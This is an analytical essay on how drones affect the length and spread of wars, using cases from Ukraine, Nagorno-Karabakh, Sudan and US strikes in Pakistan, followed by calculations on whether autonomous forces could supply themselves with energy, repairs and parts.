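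Russian and Ukrainian negotiators still met in Istanbul the next day and agreed to exchange prisoners. Four days later, Russia fired more than 400 drones and 40 missiles at Ukraine and called this its response, but it had already launched raids nearly as large in May. The drone attack crossed a threshold that many people had thought dangerous, and Russia responded with more of what it was already doing. This one case doesn't show that another attack on nuclear forces would be safe.

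### Drones over NATO countries

About 20 Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down several, and nobody was killed. Russia denied planning to hit targets in Poland. Poland asked for formal consultations with its NATO allies, who sent more aircraft and air defences to the alliance's eastern flank. Within days another drone flew over Romania for about 50 minutes, and Romania chose not to shoot it down.

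None of this brought NATO into the war. The pattern fits Lin-Greenberg's argument that governments use drones more freely but respond to them more mildly. But NATO also did not retaliate in November 2022, when a stray missile, almost certainly fired by Ukrainian air defences, killed two people in a Polish village. Its members badly want to avoid a war with a nuclear power, which may explain their restraint better than the absence of pilots does.

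The skills needed to use drones can spread even if the fighting does not. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that Mexican drug cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023. People linked to cartels later reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. Attacks had already increased before these reports, so Ukraine did not start the trend, but it may help continue it.

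### Forty-four days in Nagorno-Karabakh

Azerbaijan attacked Nagorno-Karabakh, an ethnic Armenian region inside its borders that Armenian forces had held since 1994, on 27 September 2020. Turkish-made drones and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it, destroyed much of the Armenians' air defence, armour and artillery. They also hit reserves and supplies on the way to the front. After Azerbaijani infantry took the hilltop town of Shusha, Armenia accepted a Russian-brokered ceasefire and gave up much of the territory.

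Azerbaijan's quick victory over Armenia fits the prediction that drones shorten a war when only one side has many of them. Armenia had few drones, and its mostly Soviet-era air defences were poor at stopping Azerbaijan's. Armenia could not replace its losses within weeks, and its ally Russia did not fight for it.

But Azerbaijan also had more than three times Armenia's population, a much larger economy, and Turkish support, so it might have won without drones, though perhaps more slowly. A four-day clash over the same territory in April 2016 had changed little, so the small number of loitering munitions Azerbaijan used then was evidently not enough.

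The war hardly spread, even after Azerbaijan mistakenly shot down a Russian helicopter over Armenia on 9 November, killing two of the crew. Azerbaijan apologised within hours, and Russia announced the ceasefire that night. But the ceasefire did not settle the dispute. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took the rest of the region in about a day, and more than 100,000 Armenians fled.

### Sudan's foreign drones

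Sudan's army and a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces, have been at war since April 2023. The army has used Iranian and Turkish drones. The paramilitaries have used Chinese-made drones, which the United Arab Emirates reportedly supplied, although it denies arming the group. Kempkey and colleagues count six outside states with a role in the war.

The drones have helped each side at different times. Iranian models helped the army retake parts of Omdurman, across the Nile from the capital, in early 2024. In May 2025 the paramilitaries used drones to bomb Port Sudan, which was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest front line and where the government had moved to escape the fighting. The paramilitaries had no conventional air force, but drones let them attack almost anywhere in the country. The drones spread the war to more of the country, and they may have prolonged it by helping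 whichever side was losing.

The case that drones explain the length of Sudan's current war is still weak. The country's previous civil war, between north and south, lasted from 1983 to 2005 with almost no drones. In the current war, outside states also provide guns, money and fuel, and both sides profit from gold. Each army's leaders have good reason to fear what the other would do to them after a settlement, a commitment problem that weapons did not cause. If the drone shipments stopped, the war would probably become less dangerous for people far from the front, but it might last just as long.

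### Pakistan, Yemen and humane war

The United States first carried out a drone strike in Yemen in 2002 and in Pakistan in 2004. It made more than 100 strikes in Pakistan in 2010. It later used drones in Somalia and Libya, so the campaign spread to countries where no president was likely to send a large army. Much of the campaign drew little opposition at home. In a 2015 Pew poll, 58 per cent of Americans approved of drone strikes on extremists.

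The legal historian Samuel Moyn argued in *Humane* (2021) that making war less brutal can make it easier to continue. After the torture scandals at Abu Ghraib and Guantánamo, critics of the "war on terror" concentrated on how the United States was fighting. President Obama banned torture and relied more on drones and special forces, under rules meant to protect civilians. In Moyn's account, this answered much of the criticism, so fewer people asked whether the war should go on. He traces the worry to Tolstoy, who suspected that kinder rules of war would make people more willing to fight. Moyn wanted critics to put as much effort into ending wars as into regulating them.

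Moyn blamed some of this on human-rights lawyers, especially Michael Ratner, who had fought for the rights of prisoners at Guantánamo. Joseph Margulies and Baher Azmy, who had worked with Ratner, rejected the charge that challenging illegal detention had helped prolong the war. Without those challenges, the prisoners would have suffered more, and there is little reason to think the war would have ended sooner.

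The Vietnam War and the Soviet war in Afghanistan give that reply some support, since both were brutal and neither ended quickly. Americans may also have tolerated the drone campaigns because few Americans were dying, rather than because the strikes were humane. Moyn's argument depends on concern for the people being bombed, but most research on casualties is about a country's own soldiers. The drone campaigns reduced objections to both kinds of death at once, so they cannot show which objection mattered more.

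The low cost of drone strikes did not keep them going at the same rate either. American strikes in Pakistan fell from more than 100 in 2010 to a handful in 2016, as the US government tightened its rules and withdrew troops from Afghanistan. Low losses did not make the ground war permanent, since the United States left Afghanistan entirely in 2021 even though fewer than 25 of its soldiers a year had died there since 2015. But drone strikes outlasted the ground war, as Moyn's argument would suggest. In 2022 an American drone killed the leader of al-Qaeda, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Kabul.

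Drones did not protect everyone who worked with them. In December 2009 a suicide bomber killed seven CIA officers and contractors at a base in Afghanistan that helped choose drone targets. In May 2010 a Pakistani-American tried to set off a car bomb in Times Square, and he later told a court that drone strikes were among his reasons. Gartzke's theory predicts both kinds of attack. But al-Qaeda had been killing Americans for years before the drone campaign began, so the strikes cannot have been its main motive for attacking them.

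### What a handful of wars can establish

These cases are only weak evidence about the average effect of drones, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that wars between states end at a constant rate and last 15 months on average, and that drones either leave this average unchanged or double it to 30 months. The Nagorno-Karabakh war ended after 44 days, and Ukraine's war has gone on for about 57 months. Together, these two results are about three and a half times as likely if drones double the average as if they have no effect.

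Israel's Twelve-Day War with Iran and the 39 days of fighting that followed in 2026 also involved many drones. Adding them makes the four results about equally likely whether or not drones lengthen wars. But the 2026 war restarted in July. Counting it as ongoing again makes the results about two and a half times as likely if drones lengthen wars as if they don't, so the answer depends on when that war is judged to have ended.

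Studying more cases would not by itself show whether drones make wars longer or wider, because governments do not use drones at random. An army stuck in a stalemate has more reason and more time to build them, so long wars can lead to drone use as well as result from it. The United States used drones in Pakistan partly because a ground invasion was not an option. Drones also became cheap in the same years that wars became more numerous. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 61 armed conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since the series began in 1946, but many of those conflicts have causes older than the drones.

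A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim. The war in Nagorno-Karabakh was short even though it involved many drones, and Russia's government has lost hundreds of thousands of soldiers without making peace. Changes within one war can give better evidence of cause than comparisons between wars, because the countries, leaders and terrain stay the same. When SpaceX restricted Russia's access to Starlink in early 2026, Russian forces lost some ability to coordinate, and Ukraine began to regain ground at about the same time. A study of which parts of the front had depended most on Starlink could show how much the restriction affected the fighting. It could not show whether the war will end sooner, because that also depends on what Putin and Zelensky will accept.

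## Could a force supply itself? Energy, repair and production

When SpaceX restricted Russia's access to Starlink in early 2026, it weakened an army that had plenty of drones. A force that supplied itself would not depend on outsiders in this way. Its machines would have to move cargo, refuel or recharge each other, collect energy, repair damage and build replacements. Engineers have tested machines that do parts of the first three jobs, but people still do nearly all the repair and production.

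### Moving cargo

In August 2025 a US National Guard sergeant used a tablet to send a Black Hawk helicopter carrying a load to a point 70 nautical miles (130 kilometres) away. The sergeant had trained for less than an hour, according to Lockheed Martin's *US Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025). That account comes from the manufacturer, and the helicopter was not under fire. The Army has since received its own Black Hawk that can fly with or without a pilot, and planned months of tests, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk*.

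The US Marine Corps is testing an uncrewed supply boat that sits very low in the water, a design copied from drug smugglers. Its maker says it can carry five tons over 2,000 nautical miles (3,700 kilometres), according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military seeks more ALPV capability to resupply troops* (2026). In March 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for a vessel that could carry at least 8.2 tonnes that far, keep going when communications fail, and let people take control. Bobrowski (2025) reports in *12th LLB Marines Train with ALPV, Enhance Autonomous Logistics Capabilities* that Marines who trained with the existing boat in Okinawa had to tie it up, check it before and after each trip, and coordinate with the port and with safety boats. Some were also preparing to crew small boats to unload the supply boat where there was no proper port.

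These boats could reach much further than Napoleon's wagons, but long round trips would still be a problem. At 8 knots, a boat of the size the Pentagon wants would need about 21 days to cover 2,000 nautical miles and return. The brigade of 4,000 soldiers in the American convoy study needed 54 tonnes of fuel and water a day. Supplying that much would take nearly seven arrivals a day and a fleet of about 140 boats, without accounting for ammunition, loading time or losses.

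Driverless trucks are less advanced. The US Army has chosen Carnegie Robotics to automate its heavy supply trucks and hopes to give prototypes to a unit by the middle of fiscal year 2027, or about next spring, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. Roads are harder for driverless vehicles than open sea or sky. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, points out that even Waymo's driverless taxis need remote staff to help them in difficult situations. Those taxis drive on roads the company has already checked, and they don't face enemy attack.

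### Refuelling and recharging

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has built a 55-metre ship called the USX-1 Defiant with no room for a crew. With nobody aboard, the ship connected to a refuelling vessel at sea in September 2025 and took on water in place of fuel, according to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*. The system still needs people aboard the refuelling vessel and someone to bring the fuel.

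Battery-powered ground robots need a charger nearby. The Ukrainian robot Plastun had a stated range of 25 kilometres, so it could work only 10 to 12 kilometres from its base, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. Its operators had to send it by the shortest route, even under fire, and keep the charging point close to the front, where they travelled regularly to service the machines. A company in Lviv has since developed a battery that stores more than four times as much energy and should extend the range to between 75 and 100 kilometres. If it performs that well in combat, operators could move the charger back and choose safer routes.

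Crews can also swap batteries. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports in *TerMIT Drone and the Future of Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Ukraine* that the TerMIT, a widely used Ukrainian cargo robot, travels 10 kilometres on one battery and 20 on two. Commercial docking stations already recharge small aerial drones with nobody present, and a similar station for ground robots would save technicians a dangerous trip. But the station would need its own electricity supply, and robots returning to it several times a day would show the enemy where it was.

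### An energy budget

A robot with solar panels might need no charger at all. The energy it collects in a day, in kilowatt-hours, is

A × S × η

where A is the area of the panel in square metres, S is the day's sunlight in kilowatt-hours per square metre, and η is the share that reaches the battery. In Ukraine S is roughly 5.5 in June and 0.7 in December. If η is 16 per cent, a panel of two square metres, about the size of a small robot's roof, collects 1.76 kilowatt-hours on a June day and 0.22 on a December day.

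We can estimate a robot's energy consumption from its motor power and speed. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Unveils Upgraded Vepr Ground Robot for Evacuation Logistics and Demining*, the Vepr weighs about 350 kilograms, can carry the same weight again, and has two 1.5-kilowatt motors, a top speed of 7.5 kilometres an hour and a range of nearly 40 kilometres. At full power and top speed, it would use 16 kilowatt-hours over 40 kilometres, or 0.4 kilowatt-hours per kilometre. The Murakha-Mini has two 1-kilowatt motors and can reach 15 kilometres an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Transports 250 kg of Cargo*, which gives 0.13 kilowatt-hours per kilometre by the same method. The table applies both figures to a 24-kilometre round trip, the length of the rescue near Pokrovsk.

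| Two-square-metre panel | June | December |
|---|---|---|
| Energy collected per day | 1.76 kWh | 0.22 kWh |
| Distance per day at 0.13 kWh/km | 13.5 km | 1.7 km |
| Distance per day at 0.4 kWh/km | 4.4 km | 0.6 km |
| Charging time for 24 km at 0.13 kWh/km | 1.8 days | 14 days |
| Charging time for 24 km at 0.4 kWh/km | 5.5 days | 43 days |

The robot's radio, cameras and computer also use power. At a steady 20 watts, they would use 0.48 kilowatt-hours a day, more than twice what the panel collects in December, so the battery would run down even if the robot never moved. Driving without a radio link needs a more powerful computer, which would drain the battery faster. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* concludes that fully autonomous weapons will need better batteries as well as better onboard computing.

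Solar rovers work on other worlds partly because they move slowly. The lunar rover modelled in *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (2023) uses 220 watts to drive at 0.1 metres a second, about a third of a kilometre an hour. Its panel would produce about 600 watts in direct sunlight on the Moon, where there are no clouds. At that speed, the rover would need nearly three days of nonstop driving to complete the 24-kilometre trip.

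An army could instead spread panels on the ground at the charging point. Ten robots each making one 24-kilometre trip a day would use 96 kilowatt-hours a day at the higher rate. Generating that much would take about 110 square metres of panels in June and 860 in December, more than three tennis courts. A diesel generator could produce the same electricity from about 32 litres of fuel, which is far easier to hide than the panels. Solar power could reduce fuel deliveries in summer, but the army would still need the generator in winter.

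### Why a slow boat can power itself

Larger vehicles are even less suited to solar power. Doubling all of a vehicle's dimensions gives it four times the roof area but eight times the weight. A 30-tonne armoured vehicle might have room for 15 square metres of panels and use 9 kilowatt-hours per kilometre on soft ground. It could drive about 1.5 kilometres on a day's sunlight in June and less than 200 metres in December. Driving more slowly would hardly help, because the ground's resistance to wheels and tracks changes little with speed.

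A small boat, by contrast, could run on solar power if it travelled slowly. The drag on a boat rises roughly with the square of its speed, so the power it needs rises roughly with the cube. A surveillance boat that needed 50 watts to travel at 2 knots could cover 89 kilometres in a day on 1.2 kilowatt-hours. In June, the two-square-metre panel would leave about half a kilowatt-hour for its sensors and radio. At 4 knots the boat would need 400 watts, or 9.6 kilowatt-hours a day, more than five times what the panel collects.

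Some craft can move without solar power. The rise and fall of the waves pushes a wave glider forward, so it needs solar panels only for its electronics. *Artificial Intelligence for Long-Term Robot Autonomy* (2018), a survey of robots that work for days or years, reports that wave gliders routinely travel thousands of kilometres. In 2019 a wind-powered drone from the American company Saildrone sailed around Antarctica in 196 days. Solar aircraft can also stay up for a long time if they weigh very little. The Zephyr, which has a 25-metre wingspan but weighs about 75 kilograms, flew for 64 days in 2022.

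Craft like these could remove most of the supply limit on watching an enemy, so a government could keep up a naval confrontation for months at little cost. But they are too slow to rush shells to an army, and they are fragile and often unarmed. In 2022 Iranian ships twice seized American Saildrones, and released them after US Navy ships arrived.

Ukrainian designers of heavy ground robots have turned to diesel. The four-ton Bufalo can travel 100 to 200 kilometres, depending on the size of its fuel tanks, according to Euromaidan Press' *AI sees, diesel drives, armor protects*. Its developers say electric robots cannot cover the distances that deliveries to the front now require. A fleet of Bufalos would need fuel deliveries, as trucks do.

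### Repair without a crew

DARPA designed the Defiant to spend up to a year at sea without human help. Its first ocean voyage lasted five days and covered more than 1,100 nautical miles. It sailed another 1,000 later that month, and engineers then spent the winter making it more reliable. By late March 2026 it was back at sea for software tests. Greg Avicola, who manages the programme, has emphasised how hard it is to keep a ship working with nobody aboard to maintain it.

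Suppose that a ship's essential equipment breaks down at random, once every M days on average. The chance that it will run for t days without a breakdown is

e^(−t/M)

If M is 100 days, the chance of getting through a year without a breakdown is under 3 per cent. A crew could fix most breakdowns and sail on, but an uncrewed ship might drift until somebody came to fetch it. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting the year, M would have to be about nine and a half years. Spare engines and pumps help, but they add weight and cost.

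Some breakdowns are hard to plan for. Austin Gray, an executive at a company that builds uncrewed ships, asked Steckler what would happen if a seagull flew into an engine's air intake. On a crewed ship, sailors would clear it out and check for damage. Launch equipment also wears out. An American company told Steckler that the catapults Ukraine uses for larger drones reliably break after about 20 launches. It often makes sense to replace a broken drone rather than repair it if it is cheap, but this requires producing more drones.

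Robots can help in a limited way by bringing damaged machines back. The Vepr can tow other robots off the battlefield, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, but mechanics then have to fix them. Experts far from the front guide Ukraine's mechanics by video, but the country is still short of maintenance capacity, according to CSIS.

### Making parts near the front

The most complete recent test of production near the front took place in Hawaii in July 2026. Marines aboard a ship made replacement parts, and an uncrewed boat delivered them to a US Navy vessel. The boat then carried drone components to an Army workshop, where Marines and soldiers assembled the drones before taking them to a range to test them. The whole process took less than 24 hours, according to the Naval Postgraduate School (2026), whose manufacturing research group led the test.

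People made the parts, loaded the boat and built the drones, so only the crossing took place without people aboard. Operators also controlled the boat's communications remotely. Still, printing parts on a ship could save an army weeks of waiting for a bracket or a housing. CSIS warns that armies first need the rights to the designs, a way to check that printed parts are safe, and people trained in printing. The printers also need plastic or metal powder, and they cannot produce battery cells or advanced chips.

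An army can also take materials from its enemy, as earlier armies took grain. CSIS reports that Hamas used workshops in its Gaza tunnels to turn unexploded Israeli bombs and shells into rockets and improvised explosives. This made Hamas less dependent on smuggling, but the work required skilled people and continued Israeli bombardment.

### How many drones the war uses

Ukraine and Russia get most of their drones from factories and workshops well behind the front. The estimates below show the scale of production, though they do not all count the same types of drone.

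| Estimate | Total | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian output, 2023 | 800,000 | 2,200 |
| Ukrainian output, 2024 | 2.2 million | 6,000 |
| Ukrainian output, 2025 | At least 4 million | 11,000 |
| Ukrainian plan for 2026 | 7 million | 19,000 |
| Ukrainian launches of small explosive drones, June 2026 | About 450,000 | 15,000 |
| Russian output in a year | 1.2–1.8 million | 3,300–4,900 |
| Russian launches of small explosive drones, June 2026 | 301,000 | 10,000 |

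The Ukrainian production figures and plan come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). Steckler puts Ukrainian use at about 9,000 drones a day, well below the June figure. The figure for Russian output is a Ukrainian intelligence estimate reported in TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world*. That estimate is almost certainly too low or out of date, because Russia could not keep launching 10,000 drones a day while making fewer than 5,000.

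Money seems to restrict Ukrainian production more than factory space does. According to Janes, a defence publisher, President Zelensky said in June 2025 that Ukraine could make about eight million uncrewed systems a year but could not afford to. He later put the capacity at 10 million, with plans to double it, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*. Analysts cited in another TechRadar article expected actual output of five or six million in 2026. Foreign donors gain influence over the war because their money determines how much of this capacity Ukraine can use.

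Units would use more drones if they had them. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, estimated that a brigade used several hundred small explosive drones a month but needed about 2,500. One hundred such brigades would need three million a year.

Autonomy can let an army reach more targets with the same stock of drones. Steckler cites a CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, an army needs nearly seven ordinary drones to reach one target, but only 1.3 with the better guidance. If a drone costs $500 and the guidance adds $300, the cost per target reached falls from about $3,300 to $1,070. An army could then make its stocks last five times as long, or attack five times as many targets in the same period. Ukrainian brigades would probably attack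 more targets, given how many more drones they want.

### Parts from China

Fulco notes in *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain* that Ukraine relied almost entirely on Chinese components for its military drones in 2022. It has since reduced that dependence considerably. The drone maker Vyriy says 70 to 80 per cent of its components are now Ukrainian, whereas three years ago nearly 90 per cent were Chinese. Customs data show that China's share of imported drone parts fell from nearly 90 per cent in early 2024 to 28 per cent in the first eight months of 2026. But ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026) reports that many of the parts Ukraine now buys from Poland and the Czech Republic were very likely made in China.

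The remaining Chinese parts are hard to replace. Ukraine assembles its own batteries but imports the cells, and its motor makers import magnets and copper. Its thermal cameras need foreign sensors, as well as lenses that contain germanium, which China has in abundance. Tencore, which makes the TerMIT, is developing a motor with another manufacturer to replace Chinese ones (Konyk, 2026, *Ukrainian company Tencore tests electric motors for domestically produced unmanned ground vehicles*). It will still depend on China if the magnets come from there.

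A high share of domestic parts can therefore make production look more secure than it is. Suppose a factory has frames for 200,000 drones, motors for 90,000 and battery cells for 40,000. It can build only 40,000 drones, even if it makes every part except the cells.

A Ukrainian manufacturer, Oleksandr Yakovenko, told the Associated Press that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by as much as 60 per cent and cut production by a similar amount. Higher prices would account for only part of that cut. On a fixed budget, a 60 per cent rise in the cost of each drone would reduce a planned output of seven million drones to about 4.4 million, while a 60 per cent cut in production would leave 2.8 million. The rest of the shortfall is presumably because Western suppliers could not make enough parts at any price Ukraine could pay.

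China has tightened its export controls on drones and drone parts over several years, saying that it does not want to prolong the war. ABC News reports that the controls have caused delays, raised costs and pushed Ukrainian companies to buy through third countries, but have not stopped the supply. In August 2026 the European Union reportedly exempted Ukraine from a procurement rule to let it buy Chinese components (CNA, *Europe's race to arm Ukraine*, 2026), which suggests that European governments saw no adequate alternative.

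This gives China some of the influence that the United States had over Israel in 1973, although China is not Ukraine's ally and also sells electronics and machine tools to Russia. China could favour Russia by slowing deliveries to Ukraine without announcing an embargo. Western export controls also have gaps. Steckler notes that Russian drones have used processors made by the American company Nvidia that Russia bought through unofficial dealers.

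The United States would have a harder problem in a war with China, because its enemy would control many of its supplies. American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. One manufacturer told Steckler that avoiding Chinese parts makes building a drone in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive". American shipbuilders also compete with AI data centres for engines, since the data centres use the same models in their generators.

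### Bombing the factories

An enemy can attack production directly, but small workshops are difficult targets. OSW counted 41 new Ukrainian aerospace companies in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025. Bombing one might destroy a month of its output while the others kept producing.

Large factories are easier to find. In April 2024 Ukraine flew an uncrewed light aircraft into the industrial zone at Yelabuga, where Russia builds long-range drones more than 1,000 kilometres from the border. Russia then expanded production there. A single attack rarely destroys the heavy machinery inside a factory, and a government that expects more attacks can add air defences and move some of the work elsewhere.

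The Allied bombing of Germany shows why attacks on a single component can succeed or fail. In 1943 American bombers attacked the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, because almost every German weapon needed bearings. Germany used its stocks, redesigned equipment and moved production, and a postwar American survey found no measurable effect on essential war production. Attacks on synthetic fuel plants in 1944 worked much better, cutting the plants' output of aviation fuel from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September, and Germany had no good substitute. Battery cells may be closer to fuel than to bearings, because a drone maker cannot redesign an electric drone to fly without them. But Ukraine imports its cells, so Russia would have to stop the imports rather than bomb a Ukrainian plant.

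### Old needs and new ones

Replacing soldiers with machines removes some supplies from the list, but it adds others.

| Need | What happens when machines replace soldiers at the front |
|---|---|
| Food, water and medical evacuation | Disappear at the front, but remain for crews further back |
| Ammunition | Remains |
| Fuel or electricity | Remains, with more charged batteries to carry |
| Spare parts and mechanics | Grow, especially with many different models |
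| Radio or satellite capacity | Grows, because every remotely operated machine needs a link |
| Software updates | New, and frequent when the enemy changes its jamming |
| Replacements | Come from factories instead of recruitment and training |

The savings in weight can be smaller than they seem. Suppose a robot guarding a position uses a steady 80 watts for its cameras, radio and computer, or 1.92 kilowatt-hours a day. At 0.15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, a battery for one day would weigh about 13 kilograms, and someone has to carry the empty one back. A soldier needs 5.5 kilograms of food and water a day, so the robot saves weight on deliveries only if it replaces at least three soldiers. It might well replace that many, because soldiers have to sleep and a position needs several of them to keep watch. The robot can also save power by switching off some of its equipment while it waits.

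Radio capacity is harder to stockpile than batteries. If each robot sends two megabits of video a second, 1,000 robots need two gigabits a second, and jamming may block much of the available capacity. Steckler reports that in Ukraine, hundreds of systems operating close together already interfere with one another. Autonomous navigation would reduce the need for radio capacity, but someone would still have to update the software. Domestic producers can redesign a drone within days, while changes can take months to pass through foreign suppliers.

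Uncrewed systems reduce the number of soldiers at the front more than the total number of people a force needs. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, according to Steckler, and soldiers told him that a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Doubling the production of remotely operated drones would not double the number of attacks unless the army also found pilots to fly them. Better autonomy could remove much of the need for pilots, probably sooner than it could remove the need for mechanics.

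Autonomy seems to move much of the supply limit from the front to industry. At sea and in the air, it can also let a force go farther on the supplies it carries, especially for one-way missions and slow surveillance. On land, a robot still has to carry its energy, and a large force still needs daily deliveries. Having fewer soldiers to feed makes those deliveries easier, but the force depends more on distant factories and on the countries that supply them with parts.

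The new limit also takes effect more slowly. An army without bread or fuel had to stop within days, but a factory with six months' stock of battery cells can keep working for six months after an embargo begins. The embargo would therefore make no difference to a war as short as the one over Nagorno-Karabakh. In a war lasting years, it could cut production severely unless the government found another supplier in time. China is best placed to avoid this limit because it makes so many of the parts itself.
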